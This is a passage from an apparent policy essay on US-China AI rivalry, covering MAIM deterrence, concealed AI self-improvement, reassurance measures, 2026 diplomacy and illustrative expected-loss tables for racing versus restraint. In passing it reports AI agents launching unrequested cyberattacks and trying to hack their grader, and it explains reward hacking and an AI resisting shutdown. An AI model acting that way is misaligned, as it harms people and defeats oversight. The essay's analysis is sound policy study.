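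The size of the prize makes deterrence harder but does not rule it out. Some critics argue that the prize is too large for any stable balance. If G were infinite, no finite threat would be enough. But a government that valued the prize this highly would also accept near-certain nuclear destruction for a small chance of winning it, and no government is known to think this way. IAPS observes that dominating the world is not a priority for the American public, and that the United States could achieve most of its aims in a world where China remained a great power.

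The formula also sets the value of holding back at zero, which assumes that the rival holds back too. If a government suspects that its rival is secretly continuing, holding back looks much worse and racing looks better. Secrecy therefore threatens the balance more than the size of the prize does.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses it anyway, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. Its rivals would threaten the riskiest methods in particular, which might steer it towards safer ones, and it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. If it also refused inspections and negotiations, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".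 By then, however, deterrence would have failed and the rivals would be deciding whether to fight.

A better answer is that a state told only to avoid a recursion could keep its AI programme. It could still sell models and use them in hospitals and factories, and racing would put all of this at risk. This makes the objection much weaker, provided the red line stays narrow.

Fear of losing a valuable AI industry does not restrain a state that lacks one. A country far behind might welcome an exchange of sabotage that ruined everyone's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting other countries' AI or stealing their best models. Such a state makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it might also attack a project that had not crossed any agreed line. MAIM is thus better suited to two countries with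 comparable AI industries than to a world with several nuclear powers, some of which have little AI to lose.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China would dare to carry out its threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy as evidence that vague threats can deter. If they are right, the policy should also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, and would then be free to race.

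Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Rivals might agree on this in principle, but that would not determine how a state would react when its own project was sabotaged. The United States, for example, might sincerely believe that its project was harmless.

### A laboratory that reveals nothing

The hardest case for MAIM is an American company that hands its research over to its own AI systems without releasing a new model or telling anyone outside, including the American government. This would not require a conspiracy, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

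The company's data centres would look much the same from a satellite as they did before, because they use electricity and give off heat whether the chips are doing research or answering customers' questions. The company might show other signs, such as limiting customers' use of its models to free chips for research, hiring fewer engineers, publishing less or tightening its security, but each of these has an innocent explanation. A spy inside the company, or a hacker reading its internal messages, could learn much more.

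How soon China could act would depend on how quickly the evidence built up. Suppose Chinese intelligence initially thinks it 10 per cent likely that the company has started a recursion, and receives a new report every two months. Each report has an 80 per cent chance of indicating a recursion if the company has started one, and a 20 per cent chance if it has not. The probability that it has started one rises to 31 per cent after one positive report, 64 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three.

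If the recursion needed a year to produce a decisive lead, China could be fairly confident after six months and would have another six to issue warnings and escalate, starting with cyberattacks. If it needed only three months, China would have just one report when it had to decide, and an attack would be more than twice as likely to hit an innocent company as a guilty one. Even the one-year case is optimistic, because it assumes the reports are independent. Two sources may be repeating the same rumour, or the company may have planted it. In Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes, mistaken attacks occur for much the same reason.

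A Chinese threat might not reach the people who need to hear it. The company's managers worry about competitors and investors, while Beijing would send its warning to Washington, which might know no more about the company's research than Beijing does. The threat could do the most good if it led Washington to inspect American laboratories, so that no company could provoke an attack on the country without the government's knowledge. But Abecassis mentions that a government might instead leave companies alone for fear of hurting its chance of winning the race.

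The threat would be weaker once recursive self-improvement was well under way. By then the company could have copied its improved models, and the new training methods they had discovered, to other sites. Sabotage might still slow the company down, but it could then be sure that a rival knew about its work, and it would have good reason to hide the rest better.

The most damaging objection to MAIM is that a state could conceal its project. MAIM cannot work as an arrangement that each state runs alone unless that state's spies are very good or recursive self-improvement is slow. If inspections were already in place, a hidden project would be much easier to detect, since inspectors could ask what the chips were doing. Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced so far would let either side inspect the other's laboratories.

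### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI proposes to avoid this problem by moving the red line back to the factories that make advanced chips, or to the gathering of large numbers of chips in data centres. A government can see both from outside, and would have years rather than weeks to respond. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

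An earlier line would be easier to monitor, but states would have to give up much more to respect it. A country that agreed not to build large data centres would lose many of the benefits of AI along with the danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection would then fully apply, because sabotage could hardly take more from the country than it had already given up. American technology companies are spending so heavily on computing clusters that it is hard to imagine Washington stopping them because of a Chinese threat. A line at the recursion would require less sacrifice, but crossing it would be almost impossible to detect, and nobody has yet proposed a line that avoids both problems.

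Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, had supported this kind of deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) as a way to make rivals slow each other down instead of speeding each other up. But they warned that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving missiles as the only threat, a situation they considered dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making AI systems more resilient as an alternative to threatening them. If states did this, the milder forms of sabotage would be the first to stop working.

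A government that wanted to keep those milder options usable would have to limit its own defences. IAPS says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security for AI laboratories, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and do not need missiles to stop it. The same security gaps would let rivals steal the models, so the United States would be deliberately leaving its companies' most valuable secrets exposed to China. The commenter who defended the paper was willing to count theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

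## Ways to make attack less tempting

A state that leads in AI can ease its rivals' fears in other ways than leaving its own projects open to sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups its options into three approaches: protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rivals. Each approach changes a different part of the sabotage formula, in which a rival attacks if sL > k + eC. Protection lowers s, the chance that sabotage works. The threat of retaliation raises eC, the expected cost of escalation. Reassurance lowers L, the loss that the rival hopes to avert.

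### Protecting the project

Mueller's first approach, "protect and preempt", includes defences against missiles and hackers, decoys, hardened buildings, and spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. The state pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone was planning to attack, and stricter security can slow its own research. Partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can target whatever is still exposed. The American AI industry is already hard to cripple because it is large and varied. But its companies may refuse to pay for more resilience if they see no need, and the government has limited influence over them.

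Protection also deters best when an attacker would lose a great deal by trying and failing, as in an invasion. A state whose cyberattack fails may lose almost nothing. In the earlier starting case, sabotage had a 30 per cent chance of success and was worthwhile if the chance of escalation was below 2.2 per cent. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent lowers that limit to 0.6 per cent, but the chance of escalation from a well-hidden cyberattack might still be below it.

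In Mueller's scheme, preemption means destroying the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. He warns that this could itself start a major war.

Even defensive measures can make a rival more afraid. A buried or secret laboratory is harder to watch, so the rival has to guess how far its work has advanced. A leader that nobody can hurt also has less reason to keep its promises. Suppose that new fortifications cut the chance of successful sabotage from 30 to 20 per cent, but the rival sees them as preparation for a bid for dominance and raises its estimate of L from 4 to 7. The rival would then tolerate a chance of escalation of up to 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent before, so the fortifications make an attack more tempting.

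Mueller thinks most protective measures carry little of this danger, because they give their owner hardly any new power to attack. That seems right for a backup generator or a second data centre serving banks and hospitals. It is less convincing for a hidden training site, because the rival fears the AI that the site might produce.

### Threatening to retaliate

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. But a threat to wreck the attacker's AI projects in return would not deter a state that was losing the race and would gladly see both sides' projects ruined. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, and its rival may doubt that it would follow through.

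Nuclear weapons help deter the largest attacks. Mueller notes that crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and no attacker could be sure how the United States would respond. But some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear reply, and neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

A state could make its threats to retaliate more credible by placing data centres near cities, where a strike would kill civilians and make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them far from cities so that limited attacks stay limited. The choice depends on whether a government cares more about preventing attacks or about limiting the harm from those that happen.

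An attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller therefore favours better ways to trace cyberattacks and sabotage, which would strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone. But threatening retaliation does not make waiting more attractive. Japan, for example, attacked a much stronger country in 1941 because its leaders thought waiting would be worse.

### Riding out the transition

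Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which relies mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy borrows from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

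A great advantage of this strategy is that a government could start on it immediately, without anyone's permission. But it does little to make an American AGI less frightening to China. Beijing might also worry about losing its ability to retaliate if the United States became very good at countering Chinese weapons.

Mazarr's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which adds reassurance to resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch foreign AI programmes closely and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which Mazarr extends from data centres to power grids,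 disaster recovery and training the public. The strategy aims to ensure that neither country could strike first with impunity.

Parts of this strategy conflict. Mazarr recommends public assurances and transparency, but he also recommends dispersing and hiding AI infrastructure, and hiding more of it makes a state's assurances less credible. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. An American promise not to attack could still be useful if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is more likely to come from a state guarding its monopoly, because the promise would address China's fear of being bombed as it caught up. The approach depends on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects, and he concedes that a single great threshold could change how both governments behave.

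### The fear of being trampled

None of this answers the argument's second premise, that the leader could not credibly promise to restrain itself once dominant. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what the United States could do about that. They call the outcome rivals fear most "trampling", which means using an AI-enabled decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Restraint, in their sense, means deciding not to do this even if it would be easy. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might attack because it believed otherwise.

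Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it to trample others. Suppose that Chinese leaders put the first two chances at 70 per cent each, so the chance of both is 49 per cent. Take the earlier case of a state that could lose everything (L is 10), with a 30 per cent chance that sabotage succeeds and a 2 per cent chance of escalation. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the overall chance of being trampled is above 37 per cent. China would hold back as long as it thought a dominant United States less than 75 per cent likely to trample it. If China were certain that the United States was about to become dominant, it would hold back only if it thought that likelihood was below 37 per cent.

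The promise might not have to be permanent, since a rival that expected to catch up would need protection only until it did. But the promise would cover only a country's survival, so a Chinese government that felt sure of surviving could still fear defeat over Taiwan.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making the promise credible. The power shift problem is that penalties that matter today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt the old ones. A rival could believe an American president's promise and still not trust the next president to keep it.

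States often try to prove their good intentions by paying a cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

- A sunk cost is one the state pays now, whatever it does later.
- An instalment cost is one it will have to pay in future, whatever it does.
- A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a cost only if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation.
- A reducible cost is one it pays now and can recover by behaving well, like a deposit.

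The first two fail because an aggressive government would accept them too. If it expected to gain 10 from trampling its rivals, it would give up 3 to keep them from attacking first. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but in Patell and Guest's model it has to be at least as large as the aggressive government's gain. A penalty of 3 would leave that government 7 better off for breaking its word, while a penalty of 12 would leave it 2 worse off. The larger penalty gives both kinds of government reason to keep the promise, so the rival does not need to know which kind it faces.

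Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty to make it keep its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would care less about what others thought of it. Deposits are more promising because a country that broke its word would lose something material.

### Binding a future superpower

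Some of Patell and Guest's proposals need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could give up its power to hide the most secret AI-derived weapons from all but a few members of Congress, although announcing this might suggest that such weapons were coming.

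Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. An unsuccessful 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-run attack that involved no soldiers and ended within hours.

These measures would add friction and make a broken promise more visible. They are all American rules that American officials could repeal, so they offer little protection against a determined government. Patell and Guest therefore discuss three more speculative mechanisms:

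- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it trampled anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.
- It could build "active shields", weapons that work only against an aggressor or that switch themselves off on entering a rival's territory.
- It could install a system that automatically disabled important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike.

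The chips are the most practical of these, because the United States would keep benefiting from them every day. But the penalty would shrink as the country built more data centres at home. If the chips abroad made up half of its computing capacity and its domestic capacity then grew tenfold, losing them would reduce its total capacity by only about 9 per cent. The host would also have to act before American forces could take the chips back.

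Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal, and each side would try to make them misidentify who had attacked first. Automatic penalties have a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But that mechanism threatened the weaker party, and it imposed no penalty on the United States for leaving the agreement in 2018.

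All such guarantees also have to keep working as new AI systems are built. A system that refused to help trample other countries might still help build a successor that would help. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic mechanisms today.

### Sharing, joint projects and limits

A leader could instead offer its rivals part of what AGI produces. A promise of future wealth is weak, by Powell's argument, because the leader can credibly promise only what it will be unable to take back. In the worked example of Fearon's model, if the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3, war is worth 4.5 to it and waiting is worth at most 2.35. To close the gap, the leader would have to irrevocably hand over something worth 2.15, more than twice the total benefit that the two states divide in one period.

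Sharing the technology itself, by contrast, reduces the shift in power. The leader would have to shrink the shift from 0.3 to about 0.06, giving up four-fifths of its expected gain in strength. Few governments would do that unless they thought war was otherwise likely. Mueller adds that shared technology could improve a rival's ability to attack. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, but this arrangement restrains the leader only while it still needs something in return.

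In a joint project, each country could contribute something that the other lacked, so that neither could finish alone. This dependence would weaken after training, because either partner could leave with a copy of the model. Each would also have to trust that the other had no secret project. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected America's allies to be a moderating influence.

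Limits on AI would address the commitment problem most directly, since no state would gain the power that makes its promises doubtful. Root shows why such limits are hard to agree on. In his simplest model, both economies grow fastest if the United States and China cooperate, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if each side can detect cheating and punish it later. A decisive advantage would remove the winner's incentive to cooperate, because the winner would no longer fear punishment.

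Inspectors would have to verify that known AI systems were within the limits and that there were no others. Patell and Guest consider both very difficult. Ruling out unknown systems might require tracking most of a country's large computing sites. Chips that could enforce the limits themselves may take several years to develop.

### The dead zone and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who saw enough to verify an agreement would therefore also see commercial and military secrets. Inspecting an AI model could reveal its algorithms, training data and how the armed forces use it, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. They conclude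 that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

One proposal is to regulate how states put AI into weapons, so that military systems remain recognisable. Policy has previously made technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could distinguish the two.

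A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set rules for military AI. The rules might require these systems to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or separate networks, and keep a record of their reasoning that people could follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept these standards to buy advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

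Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells at a higher price. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also major buyers of AI and can insist on their own standards.

A mark can prove that a system is military, but the main weakness of this approach is that an unmarked system could be military too. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off, and inspectors would be back in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe reject rule-setting by a single dominant country because they think AI has no suitable choke points. But the few factories that make the best chips seem to be a choke point, and a cartel that controlled access to them would have more leverage than one that relied on marks.

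Vaynman and Volpe also state that their cartel is possible only if reaching AGI first brings no massive advantage that could eliminate an adversary, and if nobody can keep a secret lead for long. These conditions contradict the first premise of the argument for preventive war. The cartel could make ordinary military competition less suspicious, but they did not design it for a rival that expects to be subordinated.

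The proposals differ most in how much a state would need to verify and in whether it could act alone.

| Proposal | What somebody has to verify | If only one state adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Nothing about the rival's compliance | Works, but secrecy may alarm the rival |
| Threats of retaliation | Who carried out an attack | Works best against large, open attacks |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Little, since the promises rest on trust | Resilience works alone, mutual promises do not |
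| Laws and official promises of restraint | Whether the leader follows its own rules | Helps somewhat if the leader adopts them |
| Chips held abroad | That the leader could not easily do without them | Works while the penalty stays large |
| Active shields | Most of the leader's arsenal | Could reassure rivals, but leaves the leader less free to fight |
| Sharing technology | That the leader is not holding back something better | Works, but the leader gives up much of its lead |
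| Joint project | That no partner has a secret project | Impossible |
| Limits on AI | Known systems and hidden computing sites | The state that stops may fall behind |
| Cartel | That unmarked systems are really civilian | Little effect |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Since May 2026 the United States and China have chosen the measures that need the least verification. After the Beijing summit, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that both leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by this phrase. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

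By the summer, the United States and China were preparing official talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would lead the agenda for Xi's September visit to Washington. Chinese commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. Efforts to reduce risk and protect intellectual property may conflict, because better protection against theft would close off one of China's peaceful ways to catch up.

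The dialogue and the incident channel that followed in September are modest but useful. The channel could help a government find out, before it retaliates, whether a damaging AI incident was an accident or sabotage. By Patell and Guest's standards, the dialogue is mostly cheap talk, since neither side gives up anything by what it says there. They still think regular meetings can help with the type shift problem, because each side gets new evidence of the other's intentions at every meeting. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

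At the Shenzhen summit that month, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The agreement to keep people involved in major military operations fits that aim. But an outsider could hardly check whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation, so each country would have to keep the promise for its own reasons, such as fear of losing control of its forces.

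*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who thought the latest American restrictions would test the improved relations. The restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they give Beijing more reason to doubt that Washington would share the benefits of AGI.

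## Weighing the dangers of racing against a rival getting AGI first

Americans who defend the chip restrictions think that a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than Chinese mistrust. In June 2026 Bessent called such a lead his country's biggest AI risk (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Critics answer that racing makes war more likely and could end with nobody in control of the AI.

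### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He also thought that a lead would make AI safer. A country far ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, whereas a country only weeks ahead would risk losing its lead if it paused. He thought the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

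Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who may change sides or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government whose AI did this work would not depend on them. If it also had a worldwide monopoly, no foreign power could bring it down.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so they can shape the rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

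Amodei nonetheless wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

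Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

But Amodei would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Chinese projects that pulled ahead would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they kept control of their AI, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he had called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

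This limit may allow less time than Amodei wants. He thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, but Pimpale puts the American lead at only about seven months. Washington would therefore have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants it to try both, but each makes the other harder. In the same essay that proposes coordination, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry dismissed his plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

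Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit Anthropic. This interest doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, and he himself ranks AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments.

### The case that racing defeats itself

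In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its developer a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. These assumptions might lead a country to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that if they hold, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. An advantage large enough to subdue a foreign rival could also free a president from courts and voters at home.

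Rendall and colleagues add that racing could cause the defeat it is meant to prevent. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. China might also feel compelled to race if it became convinced that the Americans were racing.

They regard loss of control as potentially the worst danger. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also rewards behaviour regardless of the reasons behind it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might harm people only as a side effect, by using resources they need, but it would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. That is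 a weaker claim than predicting a catastrophe, since such an AI might not be superintelligent.

A race leaves less time for alignment research and diverts money from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would make that mistake. For the same reason, a single country can achieve only a limited amount by holding back, because developers elsewhere would carry on.

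Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead over China. He seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to want such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

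Supporters of racing tend to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view by giving a country 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. They object that these payoffs understate the catastrophes that racing makes more likely, and that a country can influence whether its rival races. They concede that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible.

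A good argument for speed is that alignment researchers learn most from powerful models, so slowing AI down might slow their work as well. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when, he says, studying models to prevent later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are advanced enough to teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, a slowdown would be more useful now than it would have been then, though researchers could still be wrong about how stronger models will behave.

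### A numerical comparison

Racing and restraint are both dangerous, so the choice depends on which is more dangerous. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. They compare a country that races with one that holds back while its rival continues. Losing control of AGI counts as a harm of 100, war as 60, and a rival's monopoly on AGI as X, because people disagree most about how bad that would be.

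| Outcome | Loss | Chance if the country races | Chance if it holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 4% | 2% |
| Loss of control | 100 | 10% | 6% |
| Rival monopoly | X | 15% | 35% |

Racing has an expected loss of 12.4 + 0.15X, made up of 2.4 from war, 10 from loss of control and 0.15X from a rival's monopoly. Holding back alone has an expected loss of 7.2 + 0.35X. Racing therefore has the lower expected loss only when X is above 26. Someone who thinks a rival's monopoly would be only a third as bad as losing control of AI could still favour racing.

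The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Racing costs less if X is above |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Racing carries a 15% chance of loss of control | 51 |
| Holding back does not reduce loss of control (10% either way) | 6 |
| Racing carries an 8% chance of war | 38 |
| Holding back carries a 6% chance of war | 14 |
| Holding back carries only a 25% chance of a rival monopoly | 52 |
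| Loss of control is twice as bad | 46 |

The effect of racing on the chance of losing control matters most. Each percentage point that racing adds to that chance raises the break-even value of X by 5, compared with 3 for each percentage point it adds to the chance of war. If holding back wouldn't improve safety because a careless rival would build the dangerous AI instead, racing is better unless a rival's monopoly would do little harm. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the critics of racing is about how much racing adds to the chance of losing control.

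The break-even value also depends on how much racing reduces the chance of a rival's monopoly. In the example, racing cuts that chance from 35 to 15 percent. The reduction would be smaller if China were not seeking a monopoly, or if American racing drove it to seek one. Halving the reduction doubles the break-even value to 52.

So far the comparison treats the racing country's own monopoly as harmless. If racing adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship at home, and such a dictatorship would be a loss of 50, the break-even value rises to about 34.

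### War on both sides of the comparison

As Katzke and Futerman argue, the belief that makes winning valuable also gives a rival reason to attack, though a rival with a reason to attack may still not do so. X measures what the United States fears from a Chinese monopoly, but China's decision would depend on what it fears from an American one. China might expect less from AGI than the United States does, or doubt, as Mazarr does in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that it could stop the American project without nuclear weapons.

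Even a strong link between racing and preventive war might not make racing the worse choice. If a rival's monopoly would be as bad as losing control of AI, so that X is 100, racing has an expected loss of 27.4, against 42.2 for holding back alone. The chance of war from racing would have to rise from 4 to about 29 per cent to make the expected losses equal. If war were also as bad as losing control, 18 per cent would be enough. Burdette and Demelash, who think such a war unlikely, give little reason to expect either figure. Advocates of racing should take the risk of preventive war into account, but it defeats their case only if war is much more likely than Burdette and Demelash believe or if racing also makes loss of control much more likely.

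Restraint carries a risk of war too. A country that held back while its rival continued could face the rapid loss of power that makes attack rational in Fearon's model. If the United States fell behind under leaders who believed that only the race mattered, it might be more tempted to strike than China is today. If holding back carried a 6 per cent chance of war, a higher chance than racing carries, the break-even value of X would fall from 26 to 14.

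The danger of war continues after one side wins. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, the war risk from racing should include the risk that the winner starts a war. If the United States won the race, it might have to choose between bombing a Chinese project and letting it catch up, losing much of what the race was for.

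### Mutual restraint

Both countries could instead agree to hold back. Suppose that an agreement reduces the chance of war to 1 per cent, the chance of losing control to 3 per cent, and the chance of a rival gaining a monopoly by cheating to 10 per cent. The expected loss is then 3.6 + 0.1X, which is lower than the loss from racing or from holding back alone, whatever X is. If X is 100, the expected loss is 13.6.

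The danger is that only one country keeps the agreement. Suppose that country would then be as badly off as if it had held back alone. With X at 100, signing would still be better than racing as long as the chance of the rival breaking the agreement was below 48 per cent. So mutual restraint requires a rival willing to agree, but not complete trust.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would choose restraint. In its model, each country decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to safety. One country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. Both lose c if either accelerated. This loss covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

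Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates alone therefore has an expected net gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they face a coordination problem. Mutual restraint is stable if each country expects it of the other, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that holds back alone still suffers the shared loss and is less likely to be first. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is this kind of coordination problem, which they call a trust dilemma.

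Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so accelerating alone gains a country 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each gets 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. If c is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 60 by holding back too and only 50 by accelerating. But if the rival accelerates, the country gets 10 by holding back and 30 by accelerating, so it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

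In a longer version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn returns from their AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because these returns then matter more. This suggests an agreement would be easier to keep while AGI seemed far off. Restraint is also easier if a slower pace brings higher returns, but that is doubtful while investors reward the companies with the best models.

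Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. They also assume that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one, so a country that holds back alone does not reduce the danger. In the numerical comparison, however, holding back alone reduces the chance of losing control from 10 to 6 per cent. A country that believed this might hold back even if its rival was certain to race.

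Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to his bleaker game of mutual sabotage, and finds that each makes competition more intense and less stable. The outlook improves only when he includes dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of AGI.

In both models, governments become more willing to cooperate as they come to fear AI itself more than they fear each other. Abraham and colleagues add that restraint depends on being able to detect cheating.

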